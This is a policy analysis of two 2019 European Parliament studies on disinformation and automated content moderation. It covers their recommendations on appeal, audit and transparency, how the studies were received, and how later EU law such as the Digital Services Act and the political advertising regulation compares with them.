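The Irish abortion referendum of 2018 illustrates the trouble with Option 0, because three private companies set different rules for the same national campaign. Facebook refused foreign advertisements about the vote, Google refused all advertisements about it, and Twitter already banned abortion advertising.

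The model for Option 3 is PEGI, the European scheme that has put age and content labels on some 30,000 computer games. The model for Option 4 is Nominet, which runs the .uk internet domain. Both comparisons are loose. PEGI rates a finished product, whereas a platform must handle a constant stream of posts, many of them about disputed facts.

### The five recommendations

The study ends with five recommendations:

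1. Introduce independent appeal and independent audit of platforms' decisions as soon as feasible. Platforms also need clear rules, regular reports and notices to users, including for automated removals.
2. Avoid regulation that would encourage more automated moderation without strong human review and appeal.
3. Standardise the basics of notice, appeal and reporting, and create a body such as a social media council.
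4. Tackle disinformation mainly through media pluralism and literacy. Give users information about sources instead of promoting or demoting content, and let them understand and edit their feeds.
5. Make platforms' techniques far more transparent, because there is too little independent evidence for any regulatory certainty.

For notice and appeal, Marsden and Meyer reprint the Santa Clara Principles, which American academics and digital rights advocates wrote in early 2018. Under these principles, a company tells the user which post it removed, which rule the post broke, how the company detected it and how to appeal. If the user appeals, someone who took no part in the decision reviews it, considers any new information and gives reasons. The company also publishes how many posts and accounts it flagged and removed, broken down by rule, format, location and source of the flag.

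An auditor could check most of this. But the principles don't require figures on successful appeals, which Marsden and Meyer consider a very important measure. The principles also cover only removals and suspensions, not deprioritisation.

Marsden and Meyer also suggest that auditors should be able to replicate a platform's results. An auditor would run the version of the algorithm used at the time on the same data and check whether it gave the same result. The company could still keep the algorithm secret from the public. This test would show whether the company had described its process honestly, but not whether the algorithm was biased.

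The social media council was Kaye's idea. Like a press council, it would hear complaints from across the industry and collect public views on recurring problems such as excessive removal. Marsden and Meyer also wanted it to look for ways to reduce the harm automation does to expression and pluralism. They don't discuss how many cases it could handle. In the example with 76% accuracy, if one in a hundred of the wrongly flagged users appealed, a million posts would produce nearly 2,400 cases, and Facebook's users were posting billions of times a day. A council could realistically hear only selected cases that set precedents, and the platforms would still decide the rest.

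### Where the proposals conflict

Marsden and Meyer call legislation premature and potentially hazardous for free expression, but they also say that Options 4 and 5 give stronger support to fundamental rights. They score Option 5 highly because it would regulate electoral advertising online as it already is offline. (The study mentions scores but doesn't include a scoring table.)

Some of this tension disappears if one separates laws against false claims from laws on who paid for an advertisement or how much a party may spend, because only the first kind needs someone to judge what is true. Marsden and Meyer favour extending the existing electoral rules and say they aren't proposing a super-regulator, although Marsden had earlier suggested one called "OffData". But they define Option 5 as licensing content providers, which is a much bigger step, and the option's high score for electoral advertising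 doesn't justify such licensing.

The preference for a self-regulator is harder to defend. Marsden and Meyer think robust co-regulation is more likely to guarantee human control over the software, which is one of their main demands. Yet their closing recommendations put the council under Option 3, where its strongest sanction is to expel a company. The executive summary allows for a "self- or co-regulatory" body. If independent appeal is as urgent as they say, a law that required appeals and audits without changing the rules on content would seem to suit their argument better.

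Marsden and Meyer are also inconsistent about the Code of Practice. They list it as an example of audited self-regulation in one table and under co-regulation in another, but in the text they treat a formal audit as something it still needs. The code had no targets or agreed auditor, so in practice it was closer to Option 1, the option they like least.

Marsden and Meyer are also unclear about how much human review they want. At one point they accept suspending bots at scale if someone audits the process, but under Options 3 and 4 they suggest barring platforms from suspending any account without human intervention. Twitter was investigating 9.4 million suspect accounts every week, and spending one minute on each would require nearly 4,000 full-time reviewers. Auditing a sample would require far fewer reviewers, but a real person whom the software mistook for a bot would lose the account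 until an appeal succeeded.

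## How were the studies received, and what has EU law done since?

In October 2019, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) listed the DisinfoLab study among the background documents to a resolution on election interference. EU law has since introduced many of the safeguards that the two studies recommended, but the main law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), cites neither study.

### Early coverage

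Marsden and Meyer presented their findings to the STOA panel in Strasbourg on 13 December 2018, three months before publication. In January 2019 Marsden gave an interview for Euronews' *How can Europe tackle fake news in the digital age?*, which also quoted Paul Rübig, the panel's first vice-chair. Rübig said the study was commissioned because of "global troll industries" that worked against elected parties.

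Marsden told Euronews that he favoured co-regulation, which he described as governments telling companies to show they could regulate fake news themselves, "or we will do it for you". This is closer to self-regulation under threat than to co-regulation in the usual sense. His proposal still goes further than the published study, which called legislation premature.

He also wanted platforms to employ Europeans with training in journalism and human rights law, because moderators in California, India or the Philippines would miss national and cultural subtleties. Software could flag posts, but people would have to make the value judgements. He expected companies to resist because of the cost and to pay only if governments forced them to. His argument about culture is reasonable, but knowledge of a country's language and politics matters more than where a moderator lives, since a moderator in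 Lisbon may understand Finnish posts no better than one in Manila.

The European Science-Media Hub, which had paid for both studies, published comments from three of their authors when it announced them (Ignatidou 2019, *The promise and limitations of technological solutions to disinformation*). Marsden and Meyer asked for human review that was "independent, fully funded and externally audited", whereas their study had recommended only "strong" review. They also called an assessment of the effects on human rights "absolutely necessary" before anyone acted against disinformation. Bontcheva pointed out that deepfakes are also used outside elections, to abuse journalists with fake pornography.

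The Brussels School, one of Meyer's academic affiliations, announced the second study without assessing it, and Kritikos, who had managed both projects, summarised them on the Parliament's blog. These pieces are better evidence that the studies were publicised than of how they were received. Nobody in them disputes the studies' findings, and the closest to a criticism is Euronews's remark that the cost of Marsden's proposals could be an obstacle.

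### The Parliament's resolution

The clearest sign of parliamentary use is the European Parliament's resolution of 10 October 2019, *Foreign electoral interference and disinformation in national and European democratic processes* (2019). Its opening list of documents the Parliament took into account includes *Automated tackling of disinformation*, but not the Marsden and Meyer study. MEPs adopted the resolution by 469 votes to 143, with 47 abstentions, according to the Parliament's procedure summary, *Resolution on foreign electoral interference and disinformation* (2019).

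Such a list shows what the drafters considered relevant, but it doesn't show whether they accepted the conclusions. The resolution's numbered paragraphs don't mention the DisinfoLab study again, although some of the requests resemble the study's policy options. MEPs asked the Commission to consider measures to get platforms to label content shared by bots and make their algorithms as unbiased as possible. They also wanted more money for civil society groups and media literacy courses in schools.

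The resolution and the study differ, however, on Russia's role. MEPs called Russia the main source of disinformation in Europe, whereas Alaphilippe and colleagues found that Russian accounts had much less impact on the Brexit debate than domestic politicians did. The two statements aren't strictly contradictory, because one is about where disinformation originates and the other is about the attention it gets in one campaign, but they give rather different impressions of the problem.

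Parts of the resolution also resemble Marsden and Meyer's study, although it doesn't cite it. MEPs warned that platforms shouldn't become "privatised censorship bodies" and rejected "pure self-regulation" as an answer to election interference. Many organisations were making both points by 2019, so the similarity is weak evidence that the drafters used the study.

The Dutch Senate's website has copies of the full Marsden and Meyer study and the short options brief by Alaphilippe and colleagues, as well as the European Parliament's resolution in Dutch. The brief's web address contains the date of the resolution, so Senate staff may have collected the brief as background. They might have added the Marsden and Meyer study by mistake, because the brief refers to its own parent study as PE 624.279, which is actually the number on the cover of the Marsden and Meyer study. This is only a guess, and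 the copies don't show that any senator read either text.

The Dutch Senate's *Verslag van een nader schriftelijk overleg* (2019) records a written exchange between senators and the interior minister, Raymond Knops, from October to December about the Commission's 2018 disinformation policy. Senators from two right-wing parties, FVD and PVV, asked whether the Commission's plans could become a way to eliminate opposition to the mainstream media. Knops answered that free expression had to come first. He distinguished disinformation, which in principle is not a crime, from hate speech and terrorist content, which are, and he called transparency about the origin of information essential. Marsden and Meyer make similar points, but neither the senators nor the minister mentioned their study or the DisinfoLab study.

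### The authors' later work

Marsden and Meyer wrote a journal article, *Platform values and democratic elections* (2020), with Ian Brown, who had reviewed their study. The three ask how governments can regulate the values of companies that themselves regulate disinformation. Their definition of disinformation, the "motivated faking of news", is simpler than the study's, which also refers to public harm and profit.

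The more important difference is that *Platform values and democratic elections* explicitly argues for co-regulation in its conclusion, while the study's executive summary left open whether a social media council should be self-regulatory or co-regulatory. Marsden had defended co-regulation to Euronews before the study came out, so this was probably more a decision to state the preference openly than a change of mind.

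*Responding to Disinformation* (Marsden, Brown and Veale, 2021), a chapter in the book *Dealing with Digital Dominance*, widened the subject again, to how states regulate disinformation throughout the electoral cycle. It makes ten recommendations for "regulatory action and forbearance". The chapter combines the research for the European Parliament with a study of election cybersecurity for the Commonwealth and a study for UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Together, the three projects covered more than half the world's countries. Members of both STOA teams worked on the UNESCO study. Bontcheva co-edited it, and Meyer and Hanot contributed.

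These publications show that the authors thought the work was worth developing and that academic publishers accepted the results, but not how many other researchers agreed.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) entered into force in November 2022 and has applied to all online intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024, according to europeansources.info. It leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws and regulates how companies moderate. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Six of the act's articles correspond most closely to the studies' recommendations.

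| Article | Duty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Publish yearly figures on moderation, including indicators of the software's accuracy and its possible error rate | Doesn't set a method for measuring errors |
| 17 | Tell users why the company removed or demoted their post or suspended their account, and whether it used software | Covers only action against illegal content or breaches of the company's terms |
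| 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months; software alone may not decide them | Allows software alone to make the original decision |
| 21 | Engage with a certified outside body if a user takes a dispute there | The body can't impose a binding settlement |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year (very large services only) | The company selects the auditor |
| 40 | Give approved researchers access to data (very large services only) | The research must concern systemic risks in the EU |

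Article 17 of the DSA goes beyond the Santa Clara Principles, which Marsden and Meyer had reprinted as a model. The Principles cover only removals and suspensions, but under Article 17 users should also be told when a platform demotes their post for breaking its rules. However, if Google ranks a new outlet below the *New York Times* because it prefers "authoritative sources", the outlet has broken no rule and Google owes it no individual explanation. Article 27 does require platforms to describe the main criteria behind their recommendations, and very large platforms must offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling. This falls somewhat short of what Marsden and Meyer had wanted, which was for users to be able to understand and edit their feeds.

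The rule on human review in Article 20 is a compromise. Platforms can still remove millions of posts automatically, and people become involved when a user complains. This is much cheaper than having people check every decision, but it doesn't protect users who don't complain. The Santa Clara Principles also recommend a reviewer who had no part in the original decision, whereas the DSA requires supervision by "appropriately qualified staff".

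Under Article 21, national regulators certify dispute bodies, and a user can choose among them. The platform usually pays the fees, even if it wins. These bodies only settle individual disputes, whereas the social media council that David Kaye suggested would also work out how the whole industry could reduce the harm from automation.

The figures under Article 15 could mislead readers if a company counts only the mistakes that users prove on appeal. Suppose software removes 100,000 posts, 20,000 of them wrongly, and 1,000 of the wronged users appeal and win. The company could report an error rate of 1%, although the true rate is 20%. The figure would also leave out posts that the software should have removed but didn't. An auditor could estimate the true rate by examining a random sample of the removed posts, rather than only the company's procedures.

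Companies must also publish how many decisions they reversed after complaints, a number that Marsden and Meyer considered very important and that the Santa Clara Principles omitted. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break down their moderation staff by official EU language and describe the staff's qualifications. This addresses Marsden's worry about cultural knowledge without requiring moderators to work in Europe.

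Article 40 addresses researchers' lack of access to platform data, the most common complaint in the DisinfoLab team's survey. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which can require a very large platform to provide data that the public can't see. For public data, they can ask the platform directly, and non-profit organisations can qualify as well as universities. The team had also wanted a public repository of sponsored advertising, and Article 39 requires each very large platform to keep one. The team didn't get its proposed "information fiduciary" status, common data standards across platforms for researchers, or a general duty to label bots.

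### Resemblance and influence

Because the DSA is legislation, it is closer to the DisinfoLab options brief, which called for a "binding regulatory framework", than to Marsden and Meyer's warning that legislation might be premature. But that warning was mainly about free expression, and most of the DSA concerns procedure. A procedural law can require notice, appeal and audit without specifying which political claims are true.

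Under the Digital Services Act, a cautious company might remove or demote more lawful speech than it needs to, a risk that Marsden and Meyer would recognise. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to elections and public debate. Lawful disinformation can contribute to those risks, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The same articles require companies to consider free expression and media pluralism, and Article 8 prohibits any general obligation to monitor users' posts. The balance between these provisions depends on what the Commission treats as an adequate response.

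None of this shows that the studies influenced the law. EU regulations seldom cite expert reports, so the lack of a citation doesn't rule out influence. But many of the ideas had other sources. In March 2018, a year before the studies appeared, the Commission recommended that platforms notify users of removals, let them object, publish reports and have people oversee automated tools. It also encouraged outside dispute settlement. The studies may have helped to keep these ideas in circulation, but the DSA would probably have contained most of them anyway.

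### From code of practice to code of conduct

In June 2022, platforms and other organisations signed a stronger Code of Practice with 44 commitments, more detailed measures and a common reporting format. This partly addressed the Sounding Board's complaint that the 2018 code had no measurable objectives. In February 2025, the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed it as a code of conduct under the DSA, effective from 1 July. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) therefore lists the code as part of the DSA among the laws relevant to manipulation with generative AI.

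The main practical change is that the annual audits under Article 37 now cover the commitments a very large platform has signed. Joining is still voluntary. Twitter, now X, left in 2023, and Google told the Commission before the conversion that it wouldn't add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos. In Marsden and Meyer's terms, the result is audited self-regulation backed by law. This improves on the 2018 code, but a company can still avoid an awkward audit finding by dropping the commitment. However, the Commission may take a refusal to participate into account when it judges whether a platform has dealt with its risks.

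The same list from the Research Service includes the European Media Freedom Act, which is relevant to Marsden and Meyer's concern for pluralism. A very large platform generally has to explain its reasons and give a recognised media outlet 24 hours to reply before it suspends or restricts the outlet's content for breaking the platform's terms. This protects such outlets better than ordinary users, who get their explanation once the restriction is in place.

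### Political advertising

Marsden and Meyer distinguished electoral disinformation from other kinds and wanted existing electoral rules to apply online. The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025, takes a similar approach. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and shows the sponsor, the election it concerns and whether the advertiser targeted it at particular people. A fuller notice gives the amount spent. Online targeting requires a person's explicit consent, and advertisers may not use sensitive data such as political opinions or ethnicity to profile people. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising in the three months before an election.

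The regulation doesn't require anyone to judge whether an advertisement is true, which avoids the main objection to laws against false claims. It doesn't cover views people express in a personal capacity, so it would have had little effect on ordinary users who repeated the £350 million claim.

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, both citing operational challenges and legal uncertainty. Marsden and Meyer had criticised the way each company chose its own policy for Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum. The EU now has common rules, but the largest sellers of online advertising have again decided for themselves what campaigns may buy. Established parties with large followings can probably adapt more easily than new ones.

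### Enforcement and appeals

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, ordering X to pay €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data, keeping an inadequate advertising repository and giving its blue checkmarks a misleading design. These breaches concerned transparency or deceptive design, so the Commission did not have to decide whether any post was true.

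Two months earlier the Commission had reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to access public data, and that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems didn't let users properly explain their case or submit evidence. The findings weren't final, and the companies could contest them. But they suggest that a platform can have an appeal procedure that does little for the people who use it, and that the data access problem reported in the DisinfoLab survey persisted under the law meant to solve it, at least until late 2025.

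The first audit reports under Article 37 came out in late 2024. They assess whether a company complied with its legal duties, so a favourable opinion doesn't measure how often its software wrongly flags a post. Even the replication test that Marsden and Meyer suggested would not have established how accurate the software was.

Figures from the outside dispute bodies give a better idea of mistakes, though they cover only a tiny share of the platforms' decisions. By the Commission's count, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and they overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed. People with a strong case are more likely to pursue it, so this doesn't mean that half of all moderation decisions are wrong.
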